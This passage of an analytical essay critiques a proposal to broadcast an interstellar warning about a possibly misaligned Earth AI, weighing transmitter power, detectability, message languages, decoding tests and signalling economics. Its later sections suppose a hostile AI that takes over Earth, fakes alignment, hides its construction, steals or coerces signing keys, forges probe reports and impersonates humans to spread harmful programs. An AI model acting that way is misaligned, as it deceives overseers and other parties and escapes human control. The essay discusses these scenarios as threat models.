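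Billingham and Benford make the same distinction for Cosmic Call 1, a message that the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev sent in 1999 from a 70-meter dish at Evpatoria, in Crimea. A similar dish could recover the message from only 3 light-years away, and a receiver on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array could recover it from 19. All of its targets were farther away. By adding up four hours of signal, the same receivers could detect its energy from 108 and 648 light-years away, respectively, but this would destroy the message's content.

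Zaitsev is more hopeful in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, calculating that the Evpatoria transmitter could deliver 60 bits a second to listeners 70 light-years away. Both sides' arithmetic is right, but they assume different receivers. Zaitsev assumes the listeners have a square kilometer of antenna, which makes them about ten times as sensitive as the receiver Billingham and Benford assume. The 197 dishes in Sheikh and colleagues' calculation add up to about a thirtieth of a square kilometer.

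A tone could still serve as an opening, like the attacker's beacon, if the message kept repeating until the listeners had built something better.

### What people could transmit with now

Arecibo can no longer be used because the telescope collapsed in 2020 (Williams, 2026, *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II*). The closest substitute is the planetary radar on the 70-meter dish at Goldstone, California, when that dish is in service. Zaitsev lists its power as 480 kilowatts at a wavelength of 3.5 centimeters, which gives an EIRP of about 1.3 × 10^13 watts, two-thirds of Arecibo's. The dishes in the table would therefore need to be only about a quarter wider.

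Time on the antenna is harder to get, since Goldstone is part of the Deep Space Network and its operators need it to communicate with spacecraft. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025) examined 20 years of the network's schedules in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*. On average, four or five of the network's antennas were transmitting to the Moon or beyond at any moment, and at least one was pointing at Mars 77% of the time. There are presumably spare hours, but a warning would have lower priority than every mission.

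The network's ordinary transmissions are also much weaker than the radar. A 70-meter dish transmitting at 20 kilowatts has an EIRP of about 4 × 10^11 watts, and listeners 100 light-years away would need a 300-meter dish to read one bit a second. Fan and colleagues calculate that a telescope like the 100-meter one at Green Bank, West Virginia, could detect such a transmission from about 23 light-years away. Sheikh and colleagues give 65 light-years for the network, but they use an EIRP of 965 million watts, which looks like a mistake. Their method gives about 1,700 light-years with the antenna gain that Fan and colleagues report, again for a pure tone.

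The privately owned transmitter that Turchin suggests would have a much shorter range. Lone Signal, a private messaging project, used a 10-kilowatt transmitter. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a receiver with a square kilometer of antenna could detect its signal from up to 1.5 light-years away, which is well short of the nearest star.

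### Nearby stars or Andromeda

The beam of a 70-meter dish is about 0.038 degrees wide. At 100 light-years, it is about 4,000 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, enough to cover one star and its planets. At the distance of the Andromeda galaxy, it is about 1,700 light-years wide and covers perhaps 50 million stars.

This is the best argument for aiming at Andromeda. The earlier middle estimate was 0.3 vulnerable civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If Andromeda is similar, the chance that the beam contains one is about 1 in 7,000. The chance that any of the roughly 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth has one is about 1 in 20 million.

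But a civilization inside the vulnerable window has no advanced AI and probably has telescopes much like ours. It could have a 44-meter dish, but it is very unlikely to have one 1,100 kilometers across or to spend a year adding up faint copies of the message from one star in another galaxy. A reader asked Turchin why anyone advanced enough to have such receivers would not already have an aligned AI or be one. Turchin answered that the message could also ask for help and expose Earth's future AI as possibly misaligned. This answer effectively gives up on protecting the listeners, at least those in Andromeda.

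Choosing a distance between these extremes doesn't solve the problem. At 1,000 light-years, a 440-meter dish would be enough, and a civilization like ours could build one. But the beam covers only one star at a time, and there are roughly ten million stars within that distance. A transmitter that divided a year equally among them would point at each for about three seconds.

### How easily listeners would miss it

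Past messages have been short. Zaitsev gives details of the first four that he considers serious:

| Message | Average power | Total time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message, 1974 | 460 kW | 3 minutes | Star cluster M13, about 24,000 light-years |
| Cosmic Call 1, 1999 | 150 kW | 16 hours | 4 Sun-like stars |
| Teen Age Message, 2001 | 100 kW | 6 hours | 6 Sun-like stars |
| Cosmic Call 2, 2003 | 150 kW | 15 hours | 5 Sun-like stars |

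That is 37 hours of transmission in nearly 30 years. Zaitsev's list omits a 1983 message described in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* (Williams, 2026). Two Japanese astronomers used a dish at Stanford to send 13 pictures to the star Altair, 16.7 light-years away, for the 15th anniversary of a comics magazine. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (Cortellesi, 2020) counts 16 messages sent to 26 targets by 2020.

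To detect a message like these, listeners must have a telescope pointed at the Sun and tuned to the right frequency while the signal is passing. Breakthrough Listen, a large SETI program on Earth, typically observes a star for 15 minutes. If listeners observed the Sun for 15 minutes once a year, their chance of overlapping with a three-minute message that arrived during that year would be about 1 in 29,000.

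A planned campaign would do better, but not by much. Billingham and Benford estimate that there are 2,000 roughly Sun-like stars within 100 light-years. If one transmitter divided a year among them, each would get 4.4 hours, and listeners who looked once that year would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of looking at the right time. Zaitsev cites an estimate that senders and listeners could improve the odds by a factor of tens if they timed their efforts by an event both can see, such as an exploding star. A factor of 30 would raise the chance to about 1 in 60, provided that the listeners also use this method and choose the same explosion.

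Even if extraterrestrials detected the warning, they would probably want to hear it twice. Billingham and Benford say the cardinal rule of observational astronomy is that people believe a signal only after they have seen it repeat. Listeners who caught the warning by luck and looked again a month later would find nothing.

The usual way to make a signal more likely to be detected is to transmit it for a long time. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think that an effective program has to transmit for hundreds or thousands of years. Apai, Lin and Wagner also expect serious attempts to last centuries (*The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project*, 2026). People sending a warning about a dangerous AI can't rely on this approach, because they may not control the transmitters for that long.

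### Whether the cost is tiny

One reply to Miller and Turchin's post defends the plan by arguing that "the cost of broadcasting is tiny". This is fair if someone lends a dish for a few nights, since the electricity for a megawatt transmitter costs perhaps a few hundred dollars an hour. But sending a signal that many listeners could find would cost much more.

In *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons*, Benford, Benford and Benford (2008) work out the cheapest way to build a long-range beacon. They assume that antennas cost $1,000 per square meter and continuous microwave power costs $3 per watt. A larger antenna needs less transmitter power to produce the same signal strength, and the total cost is lowest when the builder spends equally on antenna and power. They think that reaching beyond 1,000 light-years takes an effective isotropic radiated power (EIRP) of at least 10^17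 watts. They estimate that such a beacon would cost $4.14 billion, with 0.69 gigawatts of microwave power and an antenna array 1.6 kilometers across.

In this model, cost grows with the square root of EIRP. A $50 million transmitter would have an EIRP of about 1.5 × 10^13 watts, roughly the same as the Goldstone radar, and listeners in Andromeda would need a dish some 1,300 kilometers wide to receive one bit per second from it. If they had only a square kilometer of antenna, the transmitter would need an EIRP of about 2 × 10^19 watts and would cost around $58 billion. Its beam would also be much narrower, about 150 light-years across at Andromeda, so it would cover around a hundredth as many stars.

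Benford and colleagues use the rule of thumb that running such a machine costs about 10% of its price each year. Running the $4.14 billion beacon for a century would therefore add about $41 billion.

Short pulses are cheaper to send than a continuous signal because the equipment needs less cooling. Billingham and Benford estimate that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light-years would cost $1.2 billion if it pulsed and $6.8 billion if it ran continuously. But a pulsed signal is easier to miss. *Searching for Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2008) predicts that a sender who cares about cost would sweep a beam rapidly along the plane of the galaxy, so any one listener would see it only briefly. Apai and colleagues add that a single pulse would be hard to confirm or interpret.

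The broadcast is cheap only in a form that hardly anyone would notice. Cortellesi wants future senders to publish every parameter of a transmission, along with a study of who could detect it. Miller and Turchin have not done this, though it would cost almost nothing.

### Lasers and gravitational lenses

A laser would let listeners use a much smaller telescope. Apai and colleagues consider one that fires 413 pulses a second through a one-meter mirror, each lasting ten millionths of a second and peaking at 100 megawatts. Listeners with a one-meter telescope could detect it from 65 to 72 light-years away if they recorded it for a week and added up 100 million pulses. The laser would have to travel far from the Sun so that sunlight didn't drown it out, and it would need to survive for centuries. Astronomers on Earth could easily have missed such a laser, because nearly all of their surveys use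 exposures far too long to detect such short pulses, and listeners elsewhere may miss them for the same reason.

*The Search for Directed Intelligence* (Lubin, 2016) argues that small telescopes could find laser beacons anywhere in the galaxy, and that the same strategy extends to other galaxies. The senders would need to have very powerful lasers, aim them well, choose a wavelength the listeners can detect, and keep the lasers on long enough. Nobody on Earth has a laser that powerful yet.

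Miller and Turchin also mention gravitational lensing. The Sun's gravity bends passing radio waves, so a transmitter far enough away, on the far side of the Sun from its target, could use the Sun as a lens. They give no figures, but the transmitter would have to be at least about 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and a spacecraft moving as fast as Voyager 1 would need some 150 years to get there.

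At a wavelength of 3.5 centimeters, perfect alignment would brighten the signal about three million times, but the craft's transmitter would be small. Sheikh and colleagues give Voyager's EIRP as 1.32 million watts, so a similar craft at the focus would reach about 4 × 10^12 watts, a fifth of Arecibo's EIRP. The Sun's hot outer atmosphere would probably reduce this. At 100 light-years, the bright part of the beam would be only tens of thousands of kilometers wide, so the operators would have to hit a moving planet. At Andromeda, it would cover a single planetary system instead of millions of stars. A craft with a much stronger transmitter could be worthwhile one day, but not in time for this warning.

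### What an AI could send instead

Turchin estimates that a captured civilization would transmit about ten million times as much as a healthy one. This is a guess, but it illustrates how uneven the contest between a warning and an AI's signal would be. An AI could answer one hour of warning with 1,100 years of its own signal, long enough to reach listeners who missed the warning because they were looking elsewhere.

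The AI could also use the advantage to send a brighter signal. With ten million times the EIRP, the same receiver could detect the signal from about 3,200 times as far away. Listeners in Andromeda would need a dish 1,100 kilometers wide to read the warning at one bit a second, but only 350 meters wide to read the AI's signal at that rate.

A civilization with a dish the size of Arecibo's could read a warning from an Arecibo-class transmitter up to about 700 light-years away, a range that includes some 5 million stars. It could read the AI's signal anywhere in the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion stars. The AI can't transmit at full strength to all of those stars at once, and people can't send the warning to all 5 million either. But for every star where such a dish could read the warning, there are about 20,000 where it could read only the AI's signal.

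## Writing a warning that strangers could understand

Listeners who manage to record the whole warning still have to work out what it means, without a dictionary or anyone to ask. They need to learn at least four things:

- who is sending the warning, and from which planet
- that a machine may take the senders' place
- that later signals from the same planet may be harmful
- that they should not run or build anything those signals describe until they have verified who controls Earth

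Pictures and mathematics are enough for the first, since a drawing can show a body and numbers can give the size of the Sun and the orbit of the senders' planet. The second requires ideas of time and agency, because listeners have to understand that the machine comes later and acts for its own purposes. The third requires the idea of danger, something bad that might happen but hasn't yet. The fourth is a conditional prohibition. The reciprocity rule would also require the idea of a promise and some shared notion of treating others well.

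### Drawing it

Turchin would begin with television-style images, as he expects an attacker to do. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) describes a version that doesn't need markers at the ends of lines. Its sample message has 1,271 bits, the product of the primes 31 and 41, so the bits can be arranged in a rectangle in only two ways. One gives scattered dots, and the other shows two upright creatures, a star with its planets, and some atoms. With a third prime factor, the message can be a film. Freitas suggests 11 frames of 23 by 23 dots, or 5,819 bits, which would take 97 minutes to send at one bit a second.

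A film might seem enough to convey the warning. It would show creatures on the third planet from the Sun sending out waves. A machine appears beside them, the creatures vanish, and the machine sends the waves instead. Different creatures on another planet receive the waves, build the same machine and vanish too. In a second version of the film, the creatures who receive the waves build nothing and survive.

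But the listeners have never seen a human or a machine from Earth, so they may not know which of the two shapes is alive. They could take the film for a proud history of how Earth's inhabitants improved themselves, for assembly instructions, or for a threat. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf suggests in Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* (2022) that even a rule of geometry might look aggressive to an alien, and a film in which people receive a signal from Earth and die is much easier to misread that way. The phrase "until you have verified who controls Earth" also seems hard to draw.

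Freitas has more basic doubts. Some listeners might scan images in a spiral instead of in rows. Intelligent dolphins might turn the radio signal into sound and never think of it as a picture. He also cites the psychologist Jan Deregowski, who reported that people in different cultures interpret pictures differently. Turchin's point that eyes have evolved many times doesn't fully answer this, since reading a line drawing takes more than eyes.

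### Teaching a language from nothing

*Towards a Cosmic Language*, by the mathematician Freudenthal (1980), describes how to teach ideas that nobody can draw. His language, Lincos, consists of radio pulses of different lengths and wavelengths, and the lessons begin with arithmetic. A message of four pulses, an unknown word, two pulses, another unknown word and six pulses probably means 4 + 2 = 6, but it could also mean that 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6. Freudenthal therefore teaches "equals" first and starts with sentences that contain only one new word.

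To teach time, he sends a long tone followed by a number proportional to its length. After several such tones, listeners can work out the words for "duration" and "second". A clock then ticks in the background of the whole broadcast, so later sentences can date events.

Freudenthal next teaches behavior through a kind of radio play. Actors with names such as Ha and Hi give each other sums and call the answers right or wrong. Later they make promises, refuse requests, forbid things and play games in which two players can team up against a third. Freudenthal needed several hundred pages to teach about 200 words, not counting mathematics and logic. If each page took 10,000 bits, sending 300 pages once at one bit a second would take about 35 days.

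Lincos has much of the vocabulary that a warning needs, including "before", "after", "happen", "want" and "forbid". Freudenthal also defines the beginning and end of a person's existence as the limits of what that person could have observed, which gives the sender a way to talk about death. However, he teaches that humans and animals can move by their own will and that things cannot. A sender warning about a machine with its own goals would have to contradict this lesson soon after teaching it.

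"Wrong" is also a poor substitute for "never do this". Bassi's *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* quotes a dialogue in which one actor asks another for the *x* that makes 4*x* = 10. The second answers 10/4 and hears "bad", because he has not reduced the fraction. He tries 1/4, hears "bad" again, and then gets approval for 5/2. If listeners who had studied this dialogue heard "bad" after an actor ran a program from Earth, they might conclude that he had run it incorrectly and should try again.

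A careful writer could rule that out by adding dialogues, but this would make the message longer. Bassi notes that the listeners would still need mental states like ours and a language that handles context and implication in much the same way. Musso (2001), in *Analogy as a Tool to Communicate Abstract Concepts in SETI*, proposes using analogy to explain moral ideas, but an analogy presumably works only if both sides find the same things similar.

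### A warning that listeners have to run

CosmicOS is the only language that Miller and Turchin mention by name. Its author, Paul Fitzpatrick, came across the Lincos book in a library. In CosmicOS's *Reboot* (2014), he recalls wondering what people could communicate through conversations about programs.

A CosmicOS message uses four symbols: zero, one, and marks for the start and end of an expression. It starts with mathematics and logic, in statements that come out true when a listener evaluates them. Lessons in programming follow, then logic circuits, and finally a tiny game that runs on a simulated computer. The CosmicOS outline in *Coding for contact* also includes a Turing machine and the chemical elements, but nothing about danger or prohibition. Fitzpatrick plans to convey vaguer ideas of that kind by sending simulations that listeners can run and watch.

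Putting the warning in CosmicOS simulations conflicts with the do-not-run instruction. Listeners could check the early arithmetic by hand, but they would have to run a program from Earth to read the warning. The most cautious listeners would never do so, and the rest would end up with a working interpreter for CosmicOS. Anyone can use CosmicOS for free, so a hostile AI could write its own program in it, which the listeners' computers could already run. Turchin's own paper on SETI-attacks gives CosmicOS as an example of a self-evident programming language and quotes a description of how to understand it by "treating it as a computer program and executing it".

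The senders could limit the ban to programs that arrive after a certain date, but listeners would still have to run the warning to learn the rule. The warning program would probably be harmless, because a CosmicOS message compresses to about 25 kilobytes, which a team could examine line by line. The greater risk is that listeners would have learned to run programs sent from Earth.

A picture or a Lincos text avoids the conflict, because listeners can print it and study it on paper, as Hippke and Learned recommend. But it must be sent uncompressed, which makes it much longer. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, argues that most senders would include programs simply to correct errors and decompress data. In his example, lossy compression reduces a photograph of Earth from 216 megabits to 3.2 megabits. A sender who leaves out programs loses that reduction and cannot include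 a simulation of how a dangerous machine would behave.

### What decoding tests have found

One reader of the proposal asked whether physicists who had never seen CosmicOS could decipher it. Turchin knew of no such test, but said that human hackers had broken much more complex codes. The reader doubted that the comparison was fair, because someone who breaks a code recovers a message in a language they already know. An English speaker who has never heard of Chinese writing might find a plain Chinese text harder to decipher than encrypted English.

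People have tested other messages on readers who did not know how they were designed. In a letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Freudenthal (1970) wrote that he had often given Lincos texts to conference audiences, always with success, though he admitted that this was "not a well controlled experiment".

*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a test in which Busch wrote a message of about 75 kilobits in a constructed language. He gave it to Reddick, a physicist, with the first 10% to 20% missing, as if she had tuned in late. She noticed that two strings were far more common than the others and always came in the same order, and correctly guessed that they were brackets. She then worked out the equals sign and the numbers. After about 12 hours, mostly with pencil and paper, she had decoded a description of the Sun, its planets and Earth's atmosphere. She found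 the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. Five undergraduates spent up to an hour each on the same message, and three found the brackets. Reddick also tried one of the Cosmic Call picture messages and found it trivial, because she only had to adjust the width of a window in her text editor.

In *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, Heller (2017) tested pictures on a much larger group. In April 2016 he posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook and asked people to imagine that the digits came from a star 50 light-years away. The number of digits is 7 × 359 × 757, so they form seven pages. The first three set the page size and introduce counting and prime numbers, and the other four are images with numbers for length and time. Heller asked six questions, such as how tall the aliens were and how long they lived.

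He received 66 correct solutions in just over five weeks and judged that about half were fully independent. That estimate may be too high, since only 19 had arrived by the end of 7 May, and someone posted a spoiler on Reddit that evening. But newspaper coverage also brought in many new participants that week, so the later solvers did not necessarily copy.

Freudenthal warned Lederberg that another civilization might define a physical constant with an extra factor such as 2π. Heller's units were too large by a factor of the square root of 2π, but most solvers still found the right sizes by comparing them with the signal's wavelength and travel time. However, Heller's questions told them what to look for, and aliens reading a warning would not have those questions.

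The artist Daniela de Paulis gave participants less help in A Sign in Space. In May 2023 her team sent a message from a European spacecraft orbiting Mars, and even most of the project's partners did not know what it contained. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), about 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio data in ten days, but nobody decoded it until June 2024.

The message looked like a map of stars. A father and daughter solved it by treating the dots as the start of a cellular automaton, a grid in which dots move by a fixed rule. After 6,625 steps, the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, according to the father's account, which the SETI Institute published. The designers confirmed this answer, but participants could not agree on what the amino acids represented, the television station KVIA reported. ESA asked whether they might be a recipe for destruction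 or a peaceful message.

De Paulis left the meaning open on purpose, so a sender trying to be clear should do better. Still, thousands of people had a year to study a message from other humans, and they recovered its content without learning what the senders wanted. Reading it also took a computation, although it looked like an ordinary picture, so listeners who followed a strict rule against running anything would have got no further than the dots.

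All these readers were human, with the same senses as the senders and much the same science. Heller concedes that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because no two modern cultures developed their science independently. Most of his successful solvers lived in Western Europe or on the east coast of North America, and none were in Africa, China or India, perhaps partly because he wrote in English. Smithsonian Magazine notes that some ancient human languages remain undeciphered.

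Tests on people can therefore show that a message is bad, but not that aliens would understand a good one. None of these tests involved a warning. It would be easy to give strangers a draft warning with no guiding questions, then ask what they would do with the next signal from the same sender.

A year-long campaign aimed at nearby Sun-like stars would have only 4.4 hours for each star, which is not enough time to send most of the messages above.

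| Message | Bits | Time to send once at 1 bit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 1,679 | 28 minutes |
| Freitas's film of 11 small frames | 5,819 | 97 minutes |
| One picture of 128 by 128 dots, the size in a 2022 proposal that Nautilus describes | 16,384 | 4.6 hours |
| Busch and Reddick's test, without repeats | about 75,000 | 21 hours |
| CosmicOS, at two bits a symbol | about 606,000 | 7 days |
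| Heller's challenge | 1,902,341 | 22 days |

At 100 bits a second, Heller's message would take 5.3 hours, but listeners would need a dish ten times as wide.

### Markers for buried nuclear waste

People have faced an easier version of this problem. The US government buries radioactive waste at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where it will stay dangerous for longer than any language is likely to last. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) presents the advice of two teams of outside experts. Sandia National Laboratories had asked them to design markers that would last 10,000 years and to estimate how well these would deter people from disturbing the site.

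Frank Drake, a SETI pioneer and one of the experts Sandia National Laboratories recruited, knew how easily such messages fail. Heller recounts that Drake once gave nine colleagues a draft of a picture message and got one reply, an image of an olive in a martini glass.

The experts agreed that the site must have markers and that the messages must be truthful and informative. They recommended combining languages, pictographs and scientific diagrams, with several levels of complexity. According to the abstract from Sandia National Laboratories, they also wanted the markers made of materials with little recycling value, presumably so that nobody would carry them away.

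Any such marker large enough to last 10,000 years also shows that someone once put enormous effort into this patch of desert, and a visitor who can't read it may dig to find out why. The designers could at least expect human readers, who would probably recognize a drawing of a person in pain.

An unreadable warning from Earth could attract curiosity in the same way. Cortellesi points out that a transmission nobody can interpret still reveals a technological civilization. Its recipients would probably aim more telescopes at the Sun, which is the response an attacker's beacon is meant to produce. Suppose that noticing the warning doubles a civilization's chance of picking up the AI's later program, and that everyone who understands the warning obeys it. The warning would then reduce the overall risk only if more than half of the civilizations that noticed it also understood it.

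A half-understood warning might be worse still. If listeners learn that a program from Earth will be extraordinarily capable but miss the "do not", the message will serve as an advertisement for it. In Busch's message, the codes for "equals" and "does not equal" are 01000001 and 01000100, which differ in only two of eight digits. The senders should therefore express the prohibition in several independent ways, as the waste experts advised for their own messages.

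### Whether the warning would spread the idea

Another reader objected that aliens who had never considered building an artificial mind would learn from the warning that it was possible, and might then overtake humanity. Scharf argues more generally in Nautilus that transmitted ideas could destabilize or destroy a civilization, even if the sender meant no harm.

Listeners with computers have probably thought of artificial minds already. Samuel Butler wrote about machines displacing people in 1863, before anyone on Earth had radio. But listeners would also learn from the warning that another civilization believes it is close to building an artificial mind, which might persuade some of them to try.

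The idea of thinking machines is most likely to be new to civilizations with radio but no computers, which are also among the few that could benefit from an early warning. The choice of language matters a great deal for them, because a drawing might suggest that thinking machines are possible, while CosmicOS would also give them logic circuits, a Turing machine and a course in programming. That could enable them to run a hostile program sooner.

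Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an AI from Earth will send a given civilization a program that would ruin it, and that the warning would prevent half of these disasters. The warning would then have a 5% chance of saving the civilization. It would do more harm than good if it were more than 5% likely to lead the civilization to build a fatal AI that it would otherwise have avoided. The warning helps only if an AI attacks from Earth, but it could do harm even if nothing ever went wrong here.

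The senders could avoid most of this risk by not mentioning the AI, since listeners can refuse to run programs from Earth without knowing that one of them might be a mind. The message would also be shorter and easier to draw, but the senders would have to drop the reciprocity rule, and listeners would have less reason to take the warning seriously.

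## Whether listeners would believe the warning, and its cost to later messages

Listeners who decode the warning must still decide whether to act on it. A short broadcast costs little, anyone on Earth with access to a transmitter could send it, and listeners light-years away can't punish a liar. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. A sender knows something a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. How much the receiver can learn depends on how closely their interests match. In equilibrium, where neither could do better by behaving differently, the sender divides the possible truths into intervals and reveals only which one contains the actual truth.

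Suppose the danger of running programs from Earth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Listeners want their caution to match the danger. Senders want listeners' caution to exceed the danger by a small amount *b*, perhaps because they would feel responsible for a disaster. In the usual formulas, given in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), listeners lose (danger − caution)² and senders lose (danger + *b* − caution)².

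If the senders gave an exact figure, they would exaggerate it and listeners would discount it. They can still credibly send one of two messages, "low" or "high". If the dividing line is at *x*, listeners respond to "low" with a caution of *x*/2 and to "high" with (1 + *x*)/2. Senders at the line must like both responses equally, so the caution they want, *x* + *b*, must be halfway between the two, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*. When *b* is 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and listeners who hear "high" learn only that the danger is between 0.3 and 1. When *b* reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero and the senders would say "high" whatever they knew.

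The people sending the warning probably want to protect their listeners, so *b* might be small. But Turchin's main purpose is to influence an AI on Earth, which gives people a reason to send the same alarming message whether the danger is large or slight. His proposed request for help would make this worse, because people who want to be rescued have a reason to exaggerate.

Listeners may also wonder why strangers would warn them. *SETI and Altruism* (Gilster and Cooper, 2020) points out that animals help relatives, who share their genes, or partners who may return the favor. Aliens are not our relatives, and returning a favor across interstellar distances could take centuries or millennia. Listeners who expect other species to behave in these ways might be suspicious of a wholly generous warning.

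Listeners would have some reason to believe the warning, because its senders admit something unflattering about themselves and ask only for inaction. Someone who wanted to spread a program would be unlikely to start by telling everyone not to run it. Listeners couldn't tell whether the warning represented a planet or one person with a transmitter, since, as Cortellesi notes, people have sent interstellar messages without international consultation. That would matter a great deal for a treaty, but it matters less for a warning because one person can be right about a danger.

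### Whether spending more would make it believable

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can learn anything from applicants who all have reason to praise themselves. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else.

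If that level is 1.5, a less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 they would get without studying, while a more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. So only the more productive workers study, and the same happens at any level between 1 and 2. Education works as a signal because it costs the less productive workers more, even if it teaches nothing useful.

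A powerful transmitter would not make the warning credible, because a hostile AI could build one more cheaply than people could. The beacon that Benford and colleagues priced at $4.14 billion would be a major project for any human institution but a trivial one for an AI that controlled Earth's industry. Kartik's economics paper *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* describes senders who back up their words by destroying something valuable. But listeners in another planetary system would see only how strong the signal was, and would not know what people had given up to send it.

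The date of the warning is more useful. Spence distinguishes signals, which job applicants can change, from indices, such as age, which they can't. The date is like an index, because an AI that takes over in 2032 can't make its message arrive before one that people sent in 2027. A listener who receives the warning first therefore knows that someone on Earth was worried before any program arrived. An AI might already have been in control in 2027, but it would have had little reason to send that warning.

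### How far the warning should change a listener's mind

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that programs from Earth will be hostile, which is odds of 1 to 9. According to Bayes' rule, the listener should multiply these odds by how many times more likely a warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. If such warnings come from 10% of the planets that go on to produce a hostile AI and from 2% of those that don't, a warning is five times more likely when the danger is real. The odds become 5 to 9, so the listener's belief rises from 10% to 36%.

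The factor of five is a guess, and it may be too high. People would send a warning out of fear, and people on safe planets may be almost as frightened as people on doomed ones. With a factor of two, the listener's estimate rises only to 18%. The factor could even be below one, because a society that worries enough to warn strangers might also be unusually careful with its own AI. If people on safe planets sent warnings twice as often as people on doomed ones, a listener who received one should lower the estimate to 5%.

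Whether to run a program also depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the chance that the program is hostile, *G* the gain if it is friendly and *C* the loss if it is hostile. Running it is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qC*, that is, if *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *C*). A warning changes the decision only if it raises the listener's estimate of *q* from below this threshold to above it.

| Loss if hostile, compared with gain if friendly | Not worth running above | Initial beliefs for which a fivefold warning changes the decision |
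|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 17% to 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 2.2% to 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 0.2% to 1% |
| 999 times as large | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.1% |

Listeners whose initial estimate of the danger is above the range would have refused the program anyway, and those below it will run the program despite the warning. If ruin is 99 times as bad as help is good, the listener who started with a 10% estimate of the danger would have refused even without the warning. The warning matters to someone who was almost sure the program was safe. This is roughly the position of Hippke and Learned, who would open a message from a randomly chosen sender.

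The calculation leaves out listeners who have never considered that a program from space might be hostile. Besides testimony, the warning gives them an argument that a program can hide its purpose, which they can check without trusting anyone on Earth. They might then distrust programs from every planet. This effect could be much larger than the one in the table, but only among listeners who understood the argument and had not already thought of it.

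### "Somehow verified"

To meet Miller and Turchin's condition, listeners need a way to check who controls Earth. The simplest would be an all-clear from people on Earth, but a hostile AI would send one too. Suppose people with a safe AI would send an all-clear 90% of the time and a hostile AI would send one 99% of the time. A listener who put the chance of a hostile AI at 36% after the warning should then raise it to 38% after the all-clear. Both possible senders want the listener to do the same thing, so they send the same message. In the extreme case where one party gains exactly what the other loses, cheap talk is worth no more than babbling, according to MIT OpenCourseWare.

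People could include a cryptographic public key in the warning and keep the matching private key secret. Listeners could then check whether the holder of the private key had signed a later message. This would stop another civilization from impersonating the original senders. But an AI that controlled Earth could steal the private key, or trick or force its holders into signing. Dividing the key among a hundred people in different countries might only delay this.

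A key would help more if its holders destroyed it at the first sign of a takeover. Suppose they managed this in half of all takeovers, and an AI that got the key used it 99% of the time. A signed all-clear would then lower the listener's estimate from 36% to 23%. But this works only if people notice the takeover in time, and a capable AI would try to prevent that. The senders would also have to teach listeners how the signature works, in a message that is already too long for most targets. Destroying the key in advance would prevent forgery, but then nobody could send a genuine all-clear.

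Listeners could wait a century and watch the Sun for large-scale construction. Suppose a hostile AI would have an 80% chance of building something visible by then, and a safe civilization would have a 20% chance. If listeners saw nothing, their estimate of the probability that the AI is hostile would fall from 36% to 12%. But an AI that expected them to watch could postpone its construction. Turchin thinks that a warning would push a misaligned AI to "double down to pretend to be aligned". If he is right, the warning would make the AI's visible behavior less informative.

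Waiting would also give listeners time to build a strong AI of their own, which could protect them even if they learned nothing more about Earth. Turchin thought humanity's best protection from alien programs would be to postpone SETI until people had such an AI, which could work like antivirus software. He worried that an alien AI with millions of years of development might defeat this defense. An AI from Earth would be young, at least at first, so a listener's own AI might have a better chance against it.

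*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes an "Ambassador", an AI probe that could handle first contact on its makers' behalf. Listeners could check the warning by sending a similar probe to inspect Earth. From 100 light-years away, a probe traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 1,000 years to arrive, and its report would take another 100 years to get back. A hostile AI might also capture the probe and forge its report.

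Listeners able to build such a probe would also probably be well past the vulnerable window. Hein and Baxter estimate that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain, built with 2050s technology, would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons. A civilization that could launch one and equip it to negotiate with a possible superintelligence would probably already have an advanced AI that could protect it from hostile programs.

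The civilizations that most need the do-not-run instruction therefore have no good way to meet its condition, "until you have verified who controls Earth". They would have to read it as "until you have your own AI" or "never". The senders might as well use one of those instead, and "never" is much easier to draw.

### When the warning comes from an enemy

A hostile AI can send warnings too. One of the baits Turchin describes, the "unknown threat con", is a false report of an approaching enemy. He adds that even a warning against a dangerous physics experiment could be a trick to deprive the recipients of a technology. Asking for inaction is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the sender is honest. An AI competing with others for planets to infect might well tell listeners never to run anything sent from a rival's star.

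A warning from Earth about Earth is harder to explain as a trick, but an AI could exploit it later. In the unknown threat con, the sender normally has to start by persuading listeners that an enemy exists. If people have already warned them about one, the AI can skip that step. It could pose as the surviving humans, report that the disaster has happened, and send a program that it claims is the only defense. Listeners who believed the original warning might be more likely to run the program than those who had never heard from Earth.

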